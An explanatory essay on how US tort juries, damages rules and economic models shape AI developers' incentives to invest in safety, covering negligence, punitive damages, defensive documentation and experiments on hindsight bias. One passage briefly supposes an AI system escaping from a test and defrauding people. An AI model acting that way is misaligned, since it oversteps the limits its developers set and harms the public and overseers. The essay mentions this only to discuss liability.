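# How jury behavior in tort trials would shape incentives for AI safety investment

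## How a jury verdict reaches a company's safety budget

In the United States, people harmed by a product can sue the company that made it for money under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. If the two sides do not settle, a jury of ordinary citizens often decides whether the company was at fault and how much it must pay. AI companies now face such suits, including those in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for the deaths of relatives. Defenders of tort liability expect the prospect of paying to make companies more careful, while sceptics expect companies to spend on lawyers and paperwork instead, or to keep useful products off the market.

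Civil juries are mainly an American institution. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for money, and most state constitutions contain a similar guarantee. Tort claims produce most American civil jury trials, according to Diamond and Salerno's *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*. Most other countries leave tort claims to judges. England, where the civil jury began, keeps it for a few kinds of case, such as false imprisonment and malicious prosecution.

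American tort law is mostly common law, which judges have built up case by case, and it differs from state to state. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a primer for AI developers and policymakers that can be read without legal training. It covers the grounds on which an injured person might sue a developer: negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities (where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness) and public nuisance. It also covers two possible defenses, the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

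### One claim, from injury to appeal

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a small start-up, the deployer, builds it into an app that answers questions about medicines. A man with a fever asks the app how much acetaminophen, a common painkiller, he can take with a cold remedy. The app gives a figure well above the safe limit. He takes that much, although the packet states a lower dose, and his liver fails.

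His lawyer files a complaint with a court and serves a copy on both companies, the first step that U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes for federal suits. Plaintiffs usually plead several legal theories at once. In the chatbot suits, as Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, recounts, they have combined product liability with negligence and wrongful death. The man in the example survived, so his complaint makes these claims:

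- Negligence: the developer failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken given what could be known at the time. It might, for instance, have released the model without testing its answers about doses.
- Design defect: the product had a flaw in its design. His lawyer would try to show this by pointing to a safer design that was feasible, such as a check of every dose against a pharmacy database. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.
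- Failure to warn: the companies did not tell users about a danger they knew of or should have known of.

The companies will first ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge will decide the questions of law this raises without a jury. One is whether the developer owed the man any duty of care, since he dealt only with the start-up. Developers usually do owe such a duty when the harm is physical injury. An article on the legal-analysis site Lawfare explains that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Another question is whether an AI model counts as a "product" at all. Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so the design-defect claim may fail. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only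 form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

If the judge lets the case proceed, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and lawyers question employees under oath. The man's lawyer will look for test results that showed dosing errors before release, and for messages about how managers responded. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it if the parties have no real dispute over the important facts.

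Few claims reach trial. A federal civil jury has six to 12 members, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *civil procedures*, and its verdict must ordinarily be unanimous, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. State rules vary, and in California nine of 12 jurors are enough. The judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear and instructs them on the law. The jurors then decide whether each company was at fault, whether that fault caused the injury, how to divide responsibility in percentages, and how much to award. On causation, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Here the developer would argue that the man ignored the packet.

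Jurors get less guidance than an outsider might expect. Diamond and Salerno point out that judges leave "reasonable" largely undefined, do not instruct jurors on lawyers' fees, and keep information about insurance from them. Judges also do not ask a jury deciding on fault and compensation to work out which verdict would lead future companies to spend the right amount on safety. Jurors in such cases concentrate on fairness between the two parties, so any deterrence is largely a by-product.

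After the verdict, the judge can order a new trial, reduce the award, or set the verdict aside if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. Once the judge enters a judgment, the losing side can appeal. Appeal judges look mainly for legal errors and rarely revisit the jury's findings of fact.

### Who pays what

Compensatory damages are money meant to make good the victim's loss. They cover medical bills and lost earnings, and also pain and suffering, for which no invoice exists. Suppose the jury puts the man's loss at $10 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the start-up, 30% to the developer and 20% to the man himself, for ignoring the packet. Under comparative fault, the division of responsibility in percentages, his own share comes off the total and leaves $8 million. (Many states give a plaintiff nothing once his share passes half, and a few give nothing if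 he was at fault at all.)

The start-up, however, is judgment-proof. It has no insurance and almost no money, so it cannot pay its $5 million share. In a state with several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the man collects only the developer's $3 million. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole $8 million from either company, so the developer pays all of it. The developer then has a right to recover $5 million from the start-up, but the start-up cannot pay. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills and several liability to pain and suffering. For a developer whose model runs inside thousands of small companies' products, the liability rule can matter as much as the percentages the jury assigns, and joint liability gives the developer a reason to care how those companies use the model.

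### Punitive damages and their limits

In a small minority of cases, juries award punitive damages, which are money on top of compensation, to punish and deter especially bad conduct. Carelessness alone does not justify them. The usual test, which Ramakrishnan quotes from an influential restatement of American tort law, is whether the conduct was outrageous because of an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". In practice, much depends on whether the company knew of a substantial risk and consciously disregarded it. California also requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages, and generally requires that a senior figure in the company was involved in the blameworthy conduct.

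In the medicine example, a developer that never noticed the dosing errors may be negligent, but one whose executives read a report on the errors and released the model anyway also risks punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would also invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying that it could not reduce the risk.

Several limits apply to a jury's award after the verdict. The trial judge can cut an excessive award. Many states cap punitive damages by statute, either at a fixed sum ($350,000 in Virginia) or at a multiple of compensatory damages, while California has no general cap. The Constitution also limits punitive damages in every state, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003).

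That case began with a fatal road accident in Utah. State Farm refused to settle the claims against its customer, Curtis Campbell, for $50,000, the limit of his policy. It told him that his assets were safe, then went to trial and lost. The judgment against Campbell was $185,849, which State Farm at first declined to pay in full. Campbell and his wife sued the insurer, and a jury awarded them $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut these to $1 million and $25 million, but Utah's highest court restored the $145 million.

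The US Supreme Court struck down the larger award. It told courts to weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for comparable conduct. It set no maximum ratio but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would survive. Where compensation is already substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one. A company's wealth cannot justify an award that is otherwise too high, and a jury may not punish a defendant for dissimilar acts that did not hurt the plaintiff. When the case returned to Utah, the state's highest court set the punitive award at about $9 million, nine times the compensation.

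Even with these limits, an AI developer cannot predict its exposure closely. On $8 million of compensation, a one-to-one ratio adds $8 million in punitive damages and a nine-to-one ratio adds $72 million. Compensation that large favors a lower permissible ratio, but physical injury and disregard for safety favor a higher one, because the Court counts both as signs of reprehensible conduct. The Campbells, by contrast, had suffered only distress and minor financial loss.

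### Why verdicts matter when most claims settle

According to U.S. Courts, the "overwhelming majority" of federal civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. The American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* explains that parties can settle before anyone files suit, while the jury is deliberating, or after the verdict. Even without a trial, they bargain over what a jury would probably do.

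Say the developer in the example sees a 40% chance of losing $8 million, an expected loss of $3.2 million, and would spend another $1.5 million on its defence. Any settlement below $4.7 million is then cheaper for it than a trial. If a jury in another state awards $50 million on similar facts, both sides will raise their estimates, and every pending claim will cost more to settle. Courts that face many similar suits use this effect by holding bellwether trials, early trials chosen to show what the rest may be worth. The rules of proof also affect settlements. Ramakrishnan notes that a plaintiff who must gather costly evidence of carelessness can expect a smaller settlement, and may not sue at all.

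Verdicts also affect companies through their insurance. An insurer that expects larger verdicts can raise its premiums, exclude AI from its policies or require safeguards before selling one. By May 2026, the largest AI companies were already struggling to buy as much cover as they wanted, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit. That was not an injury claim, but a company would also have to pay any uninsured part of an injury verdict. Some states, including California, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so companies must pay those themselves.

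Investors are exposed to losses that insurance doesn't cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Damages from a disaster on that scale could also exceed what the developer can pay, and beyond that point a larger verdict would not add to the deterrent.

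The general counsel, a company's chief lawyer, often turns the risk of a jury verdict into a budget request. Ramakrishnan writes that under a negligence rule, the general counsel can argue that a jury is less likely to find the company at fault if it matches or exceeds the best practice in testing and safeguards, so the spending buys some protection against ruin. This argument depends on jurors noticing good precautions and giving credit for them. It is much weaker if they judge mostly by the injury.

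### Three ways a company can respond

The developer in the example could make a real safety investment, meaning spending that lowers the chance or size of harm, regardless of how much of it a court later sees. It might pay pharmacists to test the model's answers about doses, retrain the model on the errors they find, and block any answer that gives a dose above the safe limit. Fewer people would then suffer liver damage, even if nobody sued.

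The company could turn to defensive documentation, which means creating, shaping, withholding or avoiding records to do better in court without lowering the risk of harm. Its lawyers might tell engineers to discuss dosing errors only by telephone, or advise against running the test at all. Ramakrishnan explains that this is tempting because test results can hurt a company as well as help it. The company can cite its testing as proof of care, but a plaintiff can use the results to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Tampering with records is also risky. One finding against State Farm was that its employees had altered company records to make Campbell look less to blame.

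Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's test reports reflect real safety investment or defensive documentation. In its answer to one of the chatbot suits, OpenAI cited its pre-release testing and a safety scorecard it had published. Such testing is a real safety investment if the company changes the model because of what it finds, but defensive documentation if the results only give its lawyers evidence to show a jury.

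The developer could also choose withdrawal, which means delaying, restricting or not offering a product because of the liability it may bring. It might have the model refuse every question about medicines, which would prevent the overdose but deny correct answers to people who have no doctor to ask. The motive matters because companies hold products back for other reasons too. Anthropic told investors that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A delay that the company uses to find and fix faults is a safety investment, even though it looks the same as withdrawal to customers waiting for the model.

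## What economic models predict when juries make mistakes

Economists usually assume that a company choosing between safety investment, defensive documentation and withdrawal picks the cheapest option, counting the damages it can expect to pay. Most of the calculations below also assume that the company is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes. It would treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

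### The standard model

In the standard model, a company spends x on safety, an accident happens with probability p(x), and victims lose L if it does. Accidents cost p(x)L on average, so the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)L. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) defines the efficient level of care as the x that minimizes this sum. In the model, each extra dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore stop when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which is when −p′(x)L = 1.

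Suppose a developer's product could cause an accident that costs its victims $100 million, and the developer can choose between three levels of care:

| Level of care | Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $4 million | $4 million |
| Moderate | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | $3 million |
| High | $2.5 million | 1% | $1 million | $3.5 million |

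Moderate care is best. It costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm, while high care costs another $1.5 million and prevents only $1 million more.

A negligence rule applied without error leads the company to the same choice. The jury treats moderate care as reasonable, so a company that takes it spends only $1 million and owes nothing after an accident. With no care, it would expect to pay $4 million in damages. High care would cost $2.5 million and would not reduce its liability any further.

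Strict liability, under which the company pays for every accident regardless of care, also makes moderate care the cheapest option, at $3 million, because the company's costs are then the same as society's. Both rules lead to the same safety spending, but fewer products stay on the market under strict liability. The company withdraws any product that earns it less than $3 million, whereas under negligence it keeps any product that earns more than $1 million. Shavell notes that negligence can leave too many risky activities in place because careful companies do not pay for the harm they still cause.

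### When the company cannot predict the standard

The negligence result requires the jury to identify the right standard and the company to know in advance that it will. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out what happens when the company can only guess. Let q(x) be the chance that a jury finds the company liable after an accident, which falls as the company spends more on safety. The company now minimizes x + q(x)p(x)L, and the uncertainty affects it in two ways:

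- It may escape liability even if it was careless. If it expects to pay after only 60% of accidents, preventing a dollar of harm saves it 60 cents, so it has a reason to spend too little.
- Extra care lowers its chance of paying anything at all. A company that narrowly misses the standard usually pays for the whole loss, so it has a reason to spend more than society would want, to be on the safe side.

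A company at the efficient level of care will want to spend more if −q′(x)p(x)L is greater than 1 − q(x), and less if it is smaller.

Either effect can be larger in the example. Suppose juries find the company liable after 90% of accidents if it took moderate care, but after only 10% if it took high care. Moderate care then costs the company $2.8 million ($1 million plus 90% of $2 million), and high care costs $2.6 million ($2.5 million plus 10% of $1 million). The company chooses high care, although moderate care would be better for society. Now suppose juries cannot tell the levels of care apart and find the company liable after 40% of all accidents. No care costs $1.6 million, moderate care $1.8 million and high care $2.9 million, so the company spends nothing on care. The company's incentives therefore depend at least as much on how closely verdicts track its actual precautions as on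 how often plaintiffs win.

Companies' incentives improve little if juries err equally often in both directions. Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which companies are likely to overspend even though the standards courts apply are centered on the right level. They add that comparative fault can distort spending in the same way, since q(x) can also stand for the share of the loss the jury assigns to the company.

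Whether uncertainty leads a company to take too much or too little care depends partly on which harm it must pay for. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on legal error distinguishes rules by whether they make the injurer pay for harm that would have happened even with the required care. If the company pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, narrowly missing the standard costs it almost nothing. It then has no reason to overspend on care, and Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

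### Hindsight and inflated awards

Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened, pushes juries toward a stricter standard. Suppose that after an accident, jurors think the risk was 4% with moderate care and 2% with high care, twice the true figures. High care then seems to prevent another $2 million of expected harm for $1.5 million, and jurors conclude that a reasonable company would have paid for it. A company that expects this reaction takes high care.

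A stronger bias can distort the company's safety decision less than a weaker one. If jurors blame the company after every accident, however careful it was, high care no longer protects it from liability. Moderate care becomes the cheapest option again, as it is under strict liability. But moderate care now costs the company $3 million instead of $1 million, so the company is more likely to withdraw the product.

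Inflated damages matter to a company if juries hold even careful companies liable, but not if it can be sure of escaping liability by taking reasonable care. If juries always find liability, moderate care costs the company $1 million plus 2% of the award, and high care costs $2.5 million plus 1% of the award. High care is then cheaper than moderate care for any award above $150 million, even though the true loss is $100 million. For any award below $50 million, taking no care is cheapest.

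### Harms that never reach court

Many victims never recover damages. They may not realize that an AI system contributed to their injury, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in. Suppose juries would always find the company liable, but victims sue after only one accident in four. The company's expected damages fall by three quarters. Its total expected cost, including spending on care, is then $1 million with no care, $1.5 million with moderate care and $2.75 million with high care, so it takes no care.

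Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should correct for this by raising damages in the cases that succeed to the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If that chance is one in four, the company should pay four times the harm, or $400 million, of which $300 million is punitive. Its average payment per accident is then $100 million again, which makes moderate care the cheapest option again.

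Polinsky and Shavell would use punitive damages very differently from the way the law does. They would ordinarily allow them only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, although they mention an exception for people who gain from malicious acts. A reckless company whose victims always sue would owe only compensation, while a merely careless one might owe punitive damages because its victims rarely sue. They also doubt that punishing corporations has much value apart from deterrence, since the cost often falls on shareholders and customers rather than on the employees to blame.

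The multiplier can also conflict with the constitutional limits in *State Farm*. If victims recovered after only one accident in 20, the formula would require $19 of punitive damages for every dollar of compensation, about twice the highest ratio that courts normally accept. Calandrillo (2010) argues that the ratio limit makes no economic sense and should be abolished.

Even in theory, though, a damages multiplier of one over the chance of liability is often too high. Calfee and Craswell show that it works when the company pays only for the additional harm caused by its carelessness. If the company pays for the whole loss, it has a second reason to take care, because care lowers its chance of paying. The right multiplier is then smaller and can be below one. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later compared several ways of setting penalties and found that the usual multiplier generally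 gives the wrong incentive under two of them. The company that faced liability after 90% of accidents with moderate care and 10% with high care was already spending too much, and any multiplier above one would give it more reason to overspend.

### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell's example of a judgment-proof injurer is someone with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may spend too little on its safety.

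Negligence reduces the second problem more than strict liability does. In the $100 million example, a company worth less than $50 million takes no care under strict liability, because moderate care would cost more than it saves in damages. Under an error-free negligence rule, the threshold is only $25 million, because $1 million of moderate care removes the 4% risk of losing everything. These figures don't subtract the cost of care from the company's assets. Shavell proves the general version of this result, but it relies on jurors recognizing due care, so the mistakes described above would weaken it.

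Insurance could strengthen the incentive to take care, but companies that cannot pay full damages have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. When companies do buy insurance, its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can easily confirm that a utility has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. If the insurer cannot tell good training from bad, a careful company pays the same premium as a careless one.

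In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) apply this argument to start-ups that sell legal advice written by AI. A small company can offer such a service to thousands of people at low cost, so a single systematic error may harm more customers than the company could compensate. Many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service. And people who use AI because they can't afford a lawyer are poorly placed to sue when the advice is wrong.

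According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, a company with few assets can sometimes spend too much on safety rather than too little. This can happen if the money would otherwise have gone to victims, who then in effect pay for part of the precautions. It never happens when precautions make accidents less severe without making them less likely.

### Paperwork and withdrawal

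A company can also lower its chance of liability without improving safety. Suppose that $0.3 million of defensive documentation reduces that chance to 40%. Moderate care with this documentation costs $2.1 million: $1 million for the care, $0.3 million for the documentation and $0.8 million in expected damages.

Whether the company still takes care depends on how well the same paperwork protects a careless company. If it works equally well, taking no care and buying the paperwork costs the company only $1.9 million, so it stops investing in safety. Society bears $4.3 million instead of the $3 million that moderate care alone would cost. If juries still hold careless companies liable after 90% of accidents despite the paperwork, taking no care and buying it costs $3.9 million, so the company takes moderate care and buys the paperwork too. High care costs the company at least $2.6 million and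 is not the cheapest option in either case.

The legal scholar Krawiec gives a reason to take the first possibility seriously. In many fields, American law reduces or removes liability for organizations that can show they have "effective" internal compliance programs. Krawiec found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct, and argues that they may largely be window-dressing that also lowers legal liability.

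Now suppose the product earns the company $1.8 million before any of these costs. The company would withdraw it in either case, because its cheapest option costs $1.9 million or $2.1 million. With error-free juries, it would have taken moderate care for $1 million and kept the product on the market. The public's loss or gain from the withdrawal depends on the benefits to users, which the company's earnings do not fully capture. If the product is worth $3.5 million to the company and its users together, withdrawing it causes a net loss of $0.5 million, because it costs society $3 million even with moderate care. If it is worth only $2 million, society is better off without it.

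### Why a company may choose not to learn

Safety testing differs from other precautions because the company, and perhaps later a jury, can learn from it how dangerous the product is. Suppose a company already uses moderate care and is considering an extra test that costs $0.1 million. There is a 50% chance that the product has a hidden fault, which would cause another $1 million of expected harm and cost $0.5 million to fix. Testing, and fixing the fault if there is one, would cost $0.35 million on average and prevent an average of $0.5 million of harm, so the test would be worthwhile for society.

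Under strict liability the company tests, because it would otherwise pay the $0.5 million itself. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) shows more generally that strict liability can give injurers the right incentive to investigate the risks they create. Under negligence, the company's decision depends on how juries treat ignorance. If they excuse the company because it did not know about the fault, it can avoid liability by not testing. If they reliably ask whether it should have tested, not knowing is no defense, and the company tests.

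Punitive damages can discourage testing even under strict liability. Suppose the company fixes any fault the test finds. If an accident happens later, a quarter of juries still read the test report as proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger, and they award an additional $100 million in punitive damages. With a 2% accident risk, this adds $0.25 million to the average cost of testing. The company now pays $0.6 million if it tests and $0.5 million if it doesn't, so it skips the test and leaves any fault undiscovered.

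The law limits this strategy somewhat. In a well-known American case from the 1930s, a court held tugboat owners liable because their boats lacked working radios that would have warned the crews of a storm. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI developer's position may be worse. The tug owners had failed to get equipment that would have alerted them to the danger, whereas a developer may already hold logs and risk assessments that reveal it, which a plaintiff can obtain in discovery. This makes it harder to plead ignorance, but it also gives the developer a reason not to produce such assessments.

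Insurers may share the company's preference for secrecy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. Companies then withhold the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so other companies cannot learn from them. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper, there is no reason to expect AI to be an exception.

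### Models of liability for AI

In early work on generative AI, legal scholars asked whether developers faced enough liability to affect their choices. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, found many legal obstacles to holding companies responsible for the text their systems generate. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and urged courts to consider which technical designs each ruling would encourage. Economists have since built formal models of how rulings affect design choices when there is more than one company.

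De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* whether the developer or the professional who uses an AI system should pay when a hallucination, a plausible but false output, leads to harm. In one of their examples, a doctor chooses between an established drug and a riskier operation with advice from an AI system. Advice based on a hallucination is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor can't see how much. The doctor can check the advice at some cost, but may still miss an error.

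If the doctor is liable, she has the right incentives to decide when to use the AI system and when to check it, but the developer has no reason to improve its accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only where her checks are critical and liability leads her to make them. Once the system is accurate enough not to need her checks, the developer should be liable.

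Some of their results are less intuitive. Better underlying technology can lead to worse outcomes, because users may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Better human checking can lead the developer to settle for a less accurate system. Developer liability can make doctors less willing to use AI, because a doctor who knows she will have little reason to check its advice may worry that a bad outcome would hurt her reputation.

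The model assigns the loss by a fixed rule, so it leaves out mistaken verdicts. But if juries habitually put most of the blame on the developer, the effect would be similar to that of a developer liability rule. Developers would invest more in accuracy, and users would do less checking. The model suggests that this would be useful for highly accurate systems and potentially harmful where people still need to catch errors.

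*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI system to several competing companies. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each customer over the price. The customers can add safety training before they compete for sales. In the basic version, only the customers bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties. Competition generally leads customers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little because its customers keep part of the benefit.

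Tsoy reports similar results when the developer is liable instead. This is plausible, since companies that bargain over prices can pass some of the cost of liability to each other. In the model, compulsory minimum safety levels do raise safety investment, but strict ones lower profits and may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy considers only ordinary errors that more safety training can reduce, not catastrophes.

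Companies may take care even without lawsuits if they fear losing customers. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), the operators of AI agents choose which underlying model to buy and how much to spend on checking its output. They check because they would lose future business if they cut corners. This incentive works less well for injured people who were never customers, because they have no business to withdraw. The argument for liability in catastrophic cases is mainly about those people.

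### Punitive damages for catastrophic risk

The damages multiplier for harms that escape suit does not work if the company could never pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from advanced AI is of this kind. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he gives three examples: human extinction, a disaster that stops the courts from working, and a disaster too large to insure. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. Weil believed in 2024 that insurance policies tended to max out at around $10 billion.

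His solution is to charge companies for catastrophic risks earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system injures someone in an incident that could have been much worse, the jury would estimate the uninsurable risk the company took when it released the system. The company would pay for that risk through punitive damages.

Weil imagines a company whose AI system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, given a world population of eight billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the company imposed $81 billion of expected harm, not counting future generations. If the company could expect ten smaller accidents to lead to successful suits, each accident should carry about $8.1 billion in punitive damages.

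Weil would award more of the damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, and would combine them with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, to which American law already applies strict liability. A Harvard (2026) notice for a talk that February also lists insurance requirements that would rise with a system's potentially dangerous capabilities.

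Weil prefers this to relying entirely on safety regulation because neither governments nor the companies yet know which steps would make advanced AI safe. Liability leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work that out. It would also give them a reason to delay a release by, say, six months if better tools for understanding the system might be available by then.

Juries would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about. If jurors put the chance of extinction at one in ten million instead of one in a million, the total in the example falls from $81 billion to $9 billion. Weil replies that juries need not be precise. Companies respond to the damages they expect on average, so random errors do little harm as long as juries do not consistently err in one direction. Hindsight bias, however, is a systematic error. Weil accepts that jurors should not read too much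 into a system's failure, although he thinks the way it failed can show what the developer should have known.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. They would then avoid the damages, and the public would lose the warnings that such accidents provide. In the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a real danger, which is why he ties punitive damages so closely to the connection between the small accident and the large one. A jury would also have to judge that connection for a type of disaster that has never happened.

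Awards this large bring back the judgment-proof problem. If a developer expected only a one in ten chance of a single successful suit before a catastrophe, the award in that suit would have to be $810 billion in the example, which could exceed what even a very large company can pay. Current law would not permit awards close to this size. It generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and an $8.1 billion punitive award on top of $10 million in compensation would have a ratio of 810 to one. Weil's plan therefore needs changes in the law as well as capable juries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a more modest form of strict liability that covers a narrow set of catastrophic accidents and caps what the developer owes.

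Other critics accept a role for tort law but want a smaller one. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He does not oppose regulation, but wants any new statute to state that it leaves tort claims intact.

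*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether tort law should have a leading role in governing AI development, particularly when customers misuse a system to hurt someone else. It accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its systems escaped from a test and began defrauding people. When a customer uses a system to commit the fraud, a jury must also decide how much blame the developer bears, and the developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on that share.

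## Experiments on judging precautions after an accident

The economic models predict overspending, or withdrawal, if jurors demand more care after an accident than seemed reasonable before it. Psychologists test whether people do this by asking two groups about the same precaution. One group decides in advance whether the precaution is worth its cost. The other learns that the defendant skipped it and that harm followed, then judges whether the defendant should have taken it. If people could set the outcome aside, as the law requires, about the same share of each group would favor the precaution.

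### The flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour audio tape with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth, where ice or loose boats might jam under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage. Participants were therefore told to favor hiring the operator only if they put the chance of a flood above 10% a year. The evidence was mixed. The city's disaster commission had recommended in a memo that the city consider an operator. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge.

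Twenty-five participants heard this testimony presented as a planning hearing, and six of them (24%) voted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard the same testimony presented as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of them (57%) held the city liable.

With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly lie between about 11 and 54 percentage points. The participants were also students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has to prove the case, which Kamin and Rachlinski concede may have widened the gap. But Stallard and Worthington found a similar effect. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes their study, in which knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57%.

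Verdicts can shift this much even if people's sense of the risk shifts only a little. According to Peters, a review by Rachlinski found that hindsight typically raises an event's perceived probability by 15%. In the flood study, the most common estimates were 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% cutoff, so a modest change in an estimate was enough to reverse a verdict. Hindsight should therefore matter most in close cases, and much less where a precaution was obviously cheap or obviously wasteful.

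### The railroad

Punitive damages require more than carelessness, so hindsight might affect them less. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested this with a video about a railroad. The National Transportation Safety Board had declared a section of the railroad's track hazardous and ordered it to stop running trains there. Some participants decided whether the railroad should have to obey. Others learned that it had legally kept running trains and that one had derailed and polluted a river, then decided whether it was liable for punitive damages under instructions that required malice or a reckless disregard of a grave and foreseeable danger.

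*What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) reports an experiment with 277 citizens eligible for jury service, in which 33% decided against the railroad before the accident and 67% after it. The average estimate of the chance of a serious accident rose from 34% to 59%, although participants were told to ignore what had happened since.

The amount of damage made almost no difference to whether people held the railroad liable. About half of those who knew of the accident heard that it had cost $24 million, and 68% of them found the railroad liable. The others heard that it had cost $240,000, and 66% of them did. Improving the track would have cost $2.3 million, almost ten times the smaller loss, so on those figures alone it would not have paid for itself. Hastie and Viscusi take this as a sign that jurors ignore costs and benefits. The legal scholar Lempert (1999) suggests in *Juries,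 Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that jurors may instead have thought the railroad should have expected a worse accident than the one it had.

Lempert mainly objects that the two groups received different information. In the scripts he quotes, the group deciding in advance read that derailments usually do little damage, that most cars on the line were empty, and that many trains had a single tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. The group judging afterwards read none of this reassurance. They learned that a punctured car had spilled detergent and devastated a trout hatchery, and that the railroad had already been found negligent. Even people with no hindsight bias might have reached different verdicts on such different facts.

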